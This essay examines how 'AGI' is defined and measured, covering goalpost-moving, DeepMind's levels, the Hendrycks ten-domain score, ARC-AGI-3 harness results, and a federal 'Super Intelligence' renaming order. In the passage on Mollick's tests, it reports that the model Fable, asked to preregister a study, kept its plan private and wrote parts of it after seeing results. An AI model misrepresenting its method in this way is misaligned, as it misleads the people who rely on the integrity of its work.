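Enthusiasts often complain that sceptics raise the standard each time a machine meets it. The historian Pamela McCorduck called this an "odd paradox" in *Machines Who Think*. Once AI solves a problem, people stop thinking of the solution as AI, so the field is left with only its failures. A saying attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. Taken literally, that means AI can never succeed, because anything it achieves no longer counts as AI.

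Chess is the standard example. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the game had served as a proxy for thinking but suddenly mattered less after Deep Blue's victory. The article also reports cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that people downgrade such skills to mere mechanical abilities to keep humans special.

That may be part of the reason, but people had also learned something about chess. They had assumed that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat a world champion, since people who play that well can usually learn, concentrate and plan. Deep Blue proved them wrong by winning through examining an enormous number of positions, so it would have been silly to keep treating chess as a sign of general ability.

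A friend of the Scientific American writer suggests a different standard, which is whether people from 1995 would call today's AI humanlike. He says most would. He is probably right, but first impressions are unreliable. In the 1960s, a program called Eliza imitated a psychotherapist, largely by replying with stock questions, and Kahn notes that some users believed it understood them.

Eliza and Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that passed a live Turing test competition in 2014 without matching most human abilities, gave people good reason to distrust the test long before GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025. A critic who said so in 2014 was being consistent in dismissing GPT-4.5's result, but one who had treated the test as decisive until a machine passed it needs a better explanation for doing so.

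The blogger Scott Alexander makes a different complaint in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He accuses Pinker, a psychologist, of having thought it implausible, at each new version of GPT since about 2019, that AI would get any more intelligent. If that is accurate, Pinker made refutable forecasts that failed, rather than moving a standard. His fault would be repeating the forecast without asking why the last one was wrong.

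Optimists can also make claims that cannot be refuted. Marcus complains in R&D World that for a quarter of a century people have told him they would solve the problem "next year with a little bit more data".

### When may someone change the test?

Sceptics must be free to drop a bad test, but not every test that a machine passes. A workable rule would let someone replace a test if a system passed it without having the ability it was meant to measure. They must explain how they know this and publish the new test and its pass mark before the next result comes in.

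In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Some kept the laws and blamed an unseen planet. This could have been a mere excuse, but they also calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. Popper approved of such revisions because they lead to new predictions that might fail.

Suppose a model scores 95 per cent on a test of summarising court judgments, which is meant to show that it can follow a legal argument. A sceptic discovers that summaries of those judgments were already online. She tries the model on judgments from the past week, and its score falls to 60 per cent, so she has a reason to change the test. If she announces that she will use 100 judgments from next month with a pass mark of 90 per cent, she is revising the test fairly, and she has to accept a score of 93 per cent as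 a pass. If she says only that real understanding is more than writing summaries, she has not set a standard that any score could meet.

The rule also applies to a company whose model fails a test. The company may replace the test if it missed an ability the model has, for instance because a software fault kept the model from seeing the questions, but it has to explain the problem and publish the new test first. Huang didn't do this when he changed his standard from a $1 billion company to "many tasks" and then dropped it.

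Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He had helped to develop a definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult, but then argued from the ten tasks in his bet with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, and Forrester thinks some of those tasks are closer to superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage agreed on the tasks at the end of 2024, well before that definition appeared and long before Astra, so he can't have invented them to exclude Astra. But a critic with two published standards should say which one decides whether a system is AGI, because otherwise he can always use the one that the latest model fails.

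People may also disagree about which ability a test was meant to measure. If chess was meant to measure planning, Deep Blue arguably had that ability, but if it was meant to measure the ability to plan both a game and a holiday, Deep Blue didn't. Test designers can prevent much of this argument by writing down in advance what a pass is supposed to show.

### Can a loose claim be true?

These requirements may seem too strict for a post on X. A loose statement such as "The roads are busy today" can be true even if nobody has counted the cars. Most of Huang's readers probably understood him to mean that a machine could now do a very wide range of mental work, and he may sincerely have believed it. He also had some evidence. During one benchmark, for example, Astra wrote its own software libraries partway through unfamiliar games to solve them.

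Loose claims can be both sincere and true. On a really busy day, "the roads are busy" is true by almost any sensible standard, and a listener can check by looking out of the window. But whether Astra counts as AGI varies between sensible standards, so the listener needs to know which one the speaker has in mind.

How people will use the claim also matters. The Next Web observes that the operator of "the birthplace of AGI" has a better story to tell its lenders than the operator of a building that houses a language model. Huang would want a supplier to tell him how many memory chips had arrived, not just that "plenty" had, and he could have defined AGI for his own readers in one more sentence.

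### Impressions that other people can check

A test of AGI can still rely on human impressions, as Turing's did, if someone chooses the judges and sets the rules in advance. Suppose that 60 people from different occupations each spend a month working with a remote colleague, communicating only through typed messages and shared files. For 30 of them, chosen at random, the colleague is Astra, and for the other 30 it is an experienced human. Each person then votes on whether to keep the colleague. The claim is that Astra will get at least as many votes to stay as the humans. Every vote is subjective, but if 24 people want to keep the human and only 11 want to keep Astra, the claim is false. Anyone who suspects that the voters were unusually demanding can repeat the experiment with 60 other people.

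When Brockman said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, he didn't say which abilities he had considered or how well Astra would have to do, so nobody else could repeat his judgement and get a different result. That is a problem with how he made the judgement, and he could fix it without a panel. Before OpenAI's next model comes out, he could publish a list of the tasks it would have to fail for him to say it wasn't AGI, which would also make it easier for him to find out if he was wrong.

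## How AGI merges with AI and with superintelligence

Huang and Brockman left listeners to decide what "AGI" meant. Listeners could take it to mean any chatbot that can discuss most subjects, which is roughly what many people now call "AI", or a machine that outperforms every expert at everything, which is superintelligence. Researchers have used the term in both ways. In September 2026, the US government told its agencies to call ordinary AI "Super Intelligence", without using the term "AGI".

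### Breadth and level

A machine can improve by doing more kinds of task or by doing the same tasks better. In *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper from November 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues call the first generality and the second performance. According to their definitions, as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, performance is how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level.

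A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than any human and can't do much else, so it is superhuman and narrow. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was much broader. It would attempt a poem, a recipe, a French translation or legal advice, but it did most of these worse than a professional.

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than most skilled adults | Voice dialling on an old mobile phone | GPT-3 |
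| As good as skilled adults | A good spelling and grammar checker | What many people meant by AGI |
| Better than all humans | A calculator; the chess program Stockfish | Superintelligence |

Some people broaden the term AGI to cover everything in the right-hand column, however badly it performs, while others restrict it to the bottom right-hand cell. "AGI has arrived" could therefore have been true in 2020 under the broad definition and still be false under the narrow one. The two definitions also call for very different reactions, because a machine that could outwit every government would justify drastic precautions that nobody would have thought necessary for GPT-3.

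### The argument that AGI was already here in 2023

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of GPT-4. They wanted tasks the model was unlikely to have memorised, so they asked it, for example, to draw a unicorn in a programming language for technical diagrams, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early but incomplete version of AGI.

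"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" acknowledged that its method was somewhat subjective and informal, and outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same unreleased version of GPT-4. Microsoft was selling products that used GPT-4, but it also stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI reached AGI, so salesmanship is too simple an explanation for the paper.

Later writers were less cautious. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) sets out three levels of AGI. It says the first, "Embryonic AGI", represents the state-of-the-art systems of the day, and it cites the Microsoft study as evidence that AI had reached this level "in many domains". On this scale the best available AI is already a kind of AGI, so it is pointless to ask whether AGI has arrived.

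Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, made the fullest case in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay in the magazine *Noema* in October 2023. They argued that earlier AI systems did only what they were trained for, while the new language models could handle tasks nobody had planned. The models covered many topics and languages, some handled images as well as text, and they could pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples. They also invented citations and made arithmetic mistakes, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig regarded these as flaws in a general system rather than proof that it was narrow. Part of their argument, like Brockman's three years later, was a prediction that people would look back decades on and recognise these models as the first true AGI.

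They compared the models to the 1945 computer ENIAC. It was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people still regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it to do many kinds of calculation.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the step from narrow to general guaranteed much more for computers than it did for AI. General-purpose computing has a mathematical definition, and any machine that meets it can, with enough time and memory, carry out every calculation that a faster one can. A slow general-purpose computer therefore lacks only speed and memory. No such theorem covers language models. A weak chatbot given a thousand years to plan a hospital may still produce only bad plans.

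Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right about breadth. If "general" only means "not narrow", the main contrast Goertzel wanted when he adopted the term, the chatbots of 2023 easily qualify. Calling them AGI is misleading if a listener assumes they were also as capable as people.

The 2026 *Nature* essay that Marcus and his co-authors attacked made a stronger version of the argument, saying that AI already had *human-level* intelligence. You can show that a system is broad by testing whether it makes a decent attempt at most of a wide range of tasks, but to show that it is human-level you also have to find out how well people do them.

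### DeepMind's grid

*Levels of AGI* tried to separate the two questions. It grades performance on five levels and defines each one above the lowest by a percentile of skilled adults.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
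| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces much of the grid, including its name for the last general cell, "Artificial Superintelligence". Calculators are at Level 0, a separate level for software that isn't AI. The grid therefore ranks software by more than ability, since ability alone would put a calculator next to AlphaFold.

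Morris and colleagues at DeepMind called ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI". They found these systems competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but not at most. They also wrote that "Competent AGI", which nobody had built, best matched what many earlier writers meant by AGI, so they were not claiming that AGI in the usual sense had arrived.

The name of the lowest level was a poor choice, because "emerging AGI" can mean either a system that is already AGI or one that isn't AGI yet. The confusion has since spread to the column for narrow systems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers classify AI systems, describes image generators and protein-structure predictors as "AGI systems with narrow capabilities". If a protein-structure predictor can be AGI, the word "general" no longer distinguishes AGI from narrow AI.

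*Levels of AGI* also makes breadth look simpler than it is. It defines generality relative to a target level of performance. Suppose a chatbot faces 100 kinds of office task and beats an unskilled adult at 90 of them, the median skilled adult at 40, and the 90th percentile of skilled adults at 8. Its breadth therefore depends on the standard. "General but weak" means broad at a low standard, and almost any system looks narrow if the standard is high enough.

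*Defining AI Agents* reports a related objection that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raised in 2025. *Levels of AGI* grades performance in five steps but classes breadth only as narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose five levels of generality, based on how wide a range of tasks a system has mastered. This is an improvement because nobody has to decide whether 40 kinds of office task make a system "general". But an examiner would have to distinguish 25 combinations of performance and generality, and *Levels of AGI* did not supply tests even for its own ten.

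*Unsocial Intelligence* classes the 2023 levels of AGI among "deflationary" accounts, which aim to provide a shared language and not, at least at first, a goal for the field. Such a language works only if people assessing the same system put it in the same category. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind describes the levels as a first step and says a lack of empirical grounding still makes it hard for researchers to communicate progress.

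### Ethan Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

By November 2026 the best systems were far more capable than those that Morris and colleagues had graded. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch and asked in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, whether it was AGI. He defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". He pointed out that this definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most jobs, since using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve.

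This definition specifies the tasks, the people and the standard, but not how to weight the tasks. It is stricter than the 2023 argument about level because it requires expert performance. It also covers less of human life than the word "general" suggests. Mollick's answer was "almost", which he calls "Jagged AGI".

Mollick owned a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions for programming it. Given a single request, Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games that ran on the first try.

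Mollick also asked Fable for a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed this in after a semester. But he stopped the project before it could take any payments, so he never learned whether Fable could *run* a business. Fable's own estimate of its chance of success was 20 to 40 per cent.

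The gaps were clearest where the work needed taste. Mollick asked for an enjoyable online version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable's first attempt was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, it produced a children's game with bells to ring. It also explained the rhythm and word choice of poems very confidently, without accounting for what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but found none of them by itself.

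Its research had a similar weakness. Fable picked a question about company registration, found the data and estimated that new registrations rose by about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable added another analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked Fable to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to a method before seeing the results, but Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in.

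Mollick chose the tasks and judged most of the work himself, and he gave no human expert the same assignments. "Almost AGI" is therefore one informed person's opinion. But he linked to the course and the paper, so readers who suspect he was too generous can look at them.

Mollick had already used "Jagged AGI" in April 2025 to describe OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Nineteen months later, he still uses the label but says the unevenness is no longer about simple errors or invented facts. Because what the label describes has changed so much, readers learn more from his examples than from the label.

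### When AGI means superintelligence

One of the AGI definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* requires AI to perform "all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans", which is superintelligence on DeepMind's grid. The third level in *How Far Are We From AGI*, "Ultimate AGI", is just as demanding. It describes a system that is far beyond human capacity and could improve itself without human help. Since the first level covers the AI of 2024, "AGI" on this scale includes both an ordinary chatbot and a machine that surpasses everybody.

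A respectable reason for raising the bar for AGI is that AI systems have uneven abilities, so the first one to match people at everything will probably be far better than people at many things. Suppose a good professional scores 100 at each skill, and a system scores 150 at translation, 140 at programming, 60 at planning and 50 at comic writing. If its successor doubles every score, it reaches 100 at comic writing, its weakest skill, but 300 at translation and 280 at programming. The first machine to meet a demanding definition of AGI would therefore already be close to superintelligence.

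The argument depends on the word "everything". A definition that required a score of 100 on only half of these tasks would have counted the first system as AGI, well before any system deserved to be called superintelligent. The argument also holds only if all the skills improve together. If developers concentrated on the weak ones, they might bring planning and comic writing up to 100 while translation stayed at 150.

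Anyone who equates AGI with superintelligence will misread warnings about either. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). His warning doesn't fit a system that needs a professor to notice that its website is boring. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Someone who hears that AGI arrived in September and sees that little has changed may conclude that warnings about superintelligence were exaggerated too.

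### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On September 22, 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake" and that "superintelligence" was much more accurate, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. A week later he signed an executive order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

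Donald Trump's order directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. It does not change statutes or existing contracts. *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, in Hindustan Times, includes the full text and describes the new name as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. The article cites a poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter safeguards on AI.

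The order justifies the new name by saying that today's frontier systems far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" was first used. This claim is doubtful, given how ambitious the early researchers were.

More seriously, the order applies the name to much more than frontier systems. It defines Super Intelligence as whatever already counts as artificial intelligence under federal law. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, that means a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. The system must also perceive its environment and build models from what it perceives. A modern spam filter appears to meet all of these conditions, so it is probably Super Intelligence in official American usage. It reads incoming mail, applies a model of what spam looks like and decides where each message goes.

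The order is more precise than the claims by Brockman and Huang, because it defines its term by reference to a statute. But the definition sets no threshold of ability, so the "super" adds nothing to its meaning.

The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose legislative wording for a new definition that reflects the capabilities described in the order's opening section. Those include amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity, which aren't unique to AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) points out that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the statute. Kratsios may have submitted something privately. Eight days after the deadline, Giella still gave the old statutory definition and mentioned no replacement.

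California took the opposite position within a day, when Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on September 30 to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it, unless the law required otherwise. The order, printed in Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps 'artificial intelligence' name unchanged*, says that a new name can't distract "a person of normal intelligence" from a failure to deal with the risks. Newsom was making a political point, and his order defines nothing either, but it does keep "superintelligence" available for machines that might fit the term.

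Federal agencies now use both "Super Intelligence" and "AI." Giella found a State Department page that describes an international agreement as the department's flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, and half of the twelve projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

Those slips are harmless, but in some sentences the ambiguity matters. Kratsios told the UN Security Council on September 23 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". He could have meant all AI, including spam filters and chatbots, or only machines that surpass the best human minds, which may be the most dangerous technology anyone has proposed to build. A government could sensibly reject international rules for one without rejecting them for the other. The order writes the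 term as two capitalised words and the industry usually writes it as one, but the two sound the same in a speech.

The administration used another term to single out the most capable systems. On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter, it calls for internal controls and outside audits at every company that trains and deploys "frontier models". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, also wants to keep the stronger meaning, and said Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that had reached, or was close to, "the high bar of super intelligence".

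### How much a label tells you

Information theory gives a way to measure what a word loses when it covers too much. Suppose someone picks an AI system at random and tells you whether a label fits it. If the label fits a share $p$ of all systems, the answer gives you on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information, where one bit is what you learn from the toss of a fair coin. A label that fits half of all systems gives 1 bit. One that fits 95 per cent gives

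$$0.95\times0.074+0.05\times4.32\approx0.29$$

bits, and one that fits every system gives none.

The formula is symmetrical, so a label that fits only 5 per cent of systems also gives 0.29 bits on average, and one that fits none gives no information. On the upward reading, "AGI" fits no system as long as superintelligence doesn't exist. A yes is more informative when the label is rare, though. It gives 4.3 bits if the label fits 5 per cent of systems, but only 0.07 bits if the label fits 95 per cent, because you expected it. People who want an announcement of AGI to be news therefore have a reason to keep the term rare.

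The share also depends on which systems you count. Suppose a hospital uses 1,000 AI programs, of which 50 are general chatbots and the rest do narrow tasks such as reading one type of scan. The label "general" is useful there because it separates the chatbots from the other programs. If the hospital is choosing between ten chatbots, the label fits them all and doesn't help it choose. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were comparing chatbots with the narrow systems that came before, which was still informative in 2023. By 2026, nearly all the systems that people argue about are general in this weak sense. "AGI" can therefore merge with "AI" even if nobody changes its definition, because general systems have become the usual kind.

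### Does it matter that the line is blurred?

Someone could reply that AI and AGI were never sharply separated. If generality comes by degrees, any boundary between them is arbitrary, and a graded scale is more informative than a yes or no. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves recommended a scorecard with several dimensions. On this view, we should expect the terms to merge as the technology gradually improves.

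The premise is right, and the calculation partly supports the conclusion. If systems were spread evenly over five levels, learning a system's level would give $\log_2 5\approx2.3$ bits, while a yes-or-no label can give at most one. But the advantage disappears when most systems are at the same level. If 18 out of 20 chatbots are "Emerging" and the other two are "Competent", the scale gives only 0.47 bits. Examiners' mistakes also reduce the information. Even a label that fits half of all systems loses about half its information if examiners misjudge 11 per cent of the systems that fit it and 11 per cent of those that don't.

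So the defence works for someone who reports a degree on a scale that other people can apply. For example, they can report that a system is better than nine in ten skilled adults at 30 of 100 specified tasks without having to draw a line between AI and AGI.

Gradual progress and a blurred line are not evidence that AGI has arrived, or that it hasn't. Temperature also changes by degrees, but that doesn't make every bath hot. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said he thought OpenAI had reached it, but the first remark doesn't support the second.

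Some decisions need a cutoff, even an arbitrary one. Children mature gradually, but the law still sets a fixed voting age. Officials can check that age, and nobody can change it after seeing how a particular teenager intends to vote. A contract or statute about AGI could similarly use a level on a graded scale, if its drafters fixed the level and the tests beforehand.

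## Definitions tied to published tests

Several published tests are now available to anyone who wants to choose a test for AGI in advance. Since late 2024, researchers have published a list of ten tasks, a score out of 100, a profile of ten mental faculties and a set of puzzle games. GPT-6 Astra has an almost perfect score on the games, while the latest official score out of 100 is for GPT-5, a model from August 2025.

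### Ten domains, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, led the work, and his co-authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the sceptic Gary Marcus.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. When people who do well at one kind of puzzle also tend to do well at another, psychologists group the two under one ability. The researchers adapted the theory's broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

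| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's points are divided among smaller parts. The 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning are split into 4 for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. GPT-5 scored 7, losing 2 points for induction and the point for adaptation, which involves working out an unstated rule, such as one for sorting cards, from hearing only whether each guess was right. It scored 0 for long-term memory storage, where the sample tasks include recalling the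 plot of a film from last weekend.

People score each model by hand, using the task descriptions and the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the test questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues also advise examiners to rephrase questions in case a company has tried. But two examiners can arrive at different totals, and readers then have to decide whose scoring is more reasonable.

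The pass mark is higher than the words "well-educated adult" suggest. One sample question asks for the value of $k$ that makes

$$\int_0^\infty kxe^{-2x}\,dx=1.$$

The answer is 4, and many successful lawyers couldn't work it out. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100 points represents mastery of everything on the list, which is more than having a degree. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* criticises existing tests, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. If most well-educated adults would score about 85, a system with 90 points would outscore them and still not be AGI.

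The total also depends on the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system scoring 90 per cent on speed and zero on long-term memory storage still gets 9 points for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about a system that scores 90 overall but has no lasting memory, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root penalises such gaps, but a single zero then reduces GPT-5's total to zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines a range of stricter and more lenient averages and gives GPT-5 about 24 per cent.

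Researchers who agree on the psychological theory may also weight its abilities differently. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of the theory with sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that are physical or sensory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement. A system with perfect marks for thinking and none for sensing or movement would score 50 per cent on that scale.

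GPT-5's score of 57 per cent is now out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page, and *A minimal dynamical model* still used the 2025 scores that November. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues had thought a score of 100 unlikely within a year, but readers would have to score the newer models themselves to check that forecast.

Developers often make up for a model's poor memory by giving it a very long text to work from or a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide the weakness. Examiners would have to decide whether to count them, since accepting a file of notes as memory could add several points to a model's total score without any change to the model.

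### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), by researchers at DeepMind, also lists ten abilities, but the list is different: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling your own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the marks, while DeepMind's researchers leave it out of the ten and recommend measuring it separately.

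The human comparison group is much more clearly defined. Examiners would recruit a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school, and give them the same tasks, instructions and tools as the AI system. The tasks would ideally stay private, and an outside body would check the results. For each faculty, the examiners would report the percentage of people the system outperformed.

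It is less clear which profile would amount to AGI. Kahn reads the framework as requiring at least the median human score on all ten faculties. The researchers don't set that threshold, but they write that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. Kahn's rule is a reasonable way to turn that statement into a yes-or-no test.

It can contradict a rule based on the average. In this invented example, each number is the percentage of people that a system outperforms.

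| | Jagged system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of the faculties | 95 each | 55 each |
| Learning | 20 | 55 |
| Social cognition | 30 | 55 |
| Average | 81 | 55 |
| Average of at least 50? | Yes | Yes |
| At least 50 on every faculty? | No | Yes |

The jagged system scores far higher on average, but only the even one counts as AGI under the every-faculty rule. The stricter rule makes sense if a weakness in one faculty undermines all the others. It makes less sense if the system can compensate, as a forgetful person can by keeping a diary. DeepMind's researchers say that research is still needed to find out how much each faculty matters for real work.

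Most people would probably fail the every-faculty rule too, even though it sounds like "as good as a typical person". If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them, since $(1/2)^{10}=1/1024$. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If the scores follow bell curves and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to one in eleven.

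Measurement errors make the rule even stricter. Suppose a system is slightly above the median on everything, but each of the ten tests has a 10 per cent chance of putting it below. If the errors are independent, it passes all ten only about 35 per cent of the time, because $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$. The researchers know that the same system can score very differently on repeated attempts, and they want examiners to report the uncertainty.

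This is still a plan, because the three profiles DeepMind published describe hypothetical systems. Good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are especially scarce. DeepMind announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for help building the missing tests, according to Kahn.

### ARC-AGI and the software around the model

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, because a system trained on a lot of text can answer many exam questions from memory. The first version, from 2019, consists of static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the test-taker has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Most people see the pattern in seconds. OpenAI's o3 came close to solving the first version in late 2024. ARC-AGI-2 followed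 in 2025 with the same format but harder rules, often several in one puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the still puzzles with games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that each version goes further than the last because the tests have to keep up with the systems. Chollet pointed out in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* that even the best models at first scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. He said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

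The improvement came within six months. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent in another, the Provider Adapter. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
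|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with the maximum in the standard harness. OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders describe how the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long game. When they kept the reasoning and used summaries for the older material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

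Many people then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness, which is still a large improvement on Sol's score.

The right harness depends on the question being asked. The standard one is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But human players remembered their reasoning between moves, so the Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with them, and it is closer to how customers use the model. DeepMind's researchers also prefer to test the whole system, though they admit that this is a bit like calling someone more intelligent for having a calculator.

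ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it, which leaves out anyone who failed. Astra, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, beat that baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, but Bigio and Sanders estimate from its records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public ones. Astra's score of 62.7 comes from a different set of games, so the comparison is rough, but Astra may have beaten the average tester in either harness.

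ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It measures efficiency by counting actions, but measuring by cost gives a different result. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts at that rate.

OpenAI also drew criticism for how it reported its results. Live Science reports that an early draft of the launch material gave Astra's score as 98.6 per cent, and that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected the company of rerunning tests with slightly different settings to find the highest score. Both that score and the published one appear in ARC Prize's results at different levels of effort, so OpenAI may simply have replaced one real score with a better one. Its changes to Astra's hallucination rate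 are harder to explain. After the launch, the company cut the published rate from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent, then changed it back.

ARC Prize refused to call Astra AGI. It had already said when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life, and Toby Walsh told Information Age that they measure only "a very specific part of AGI".

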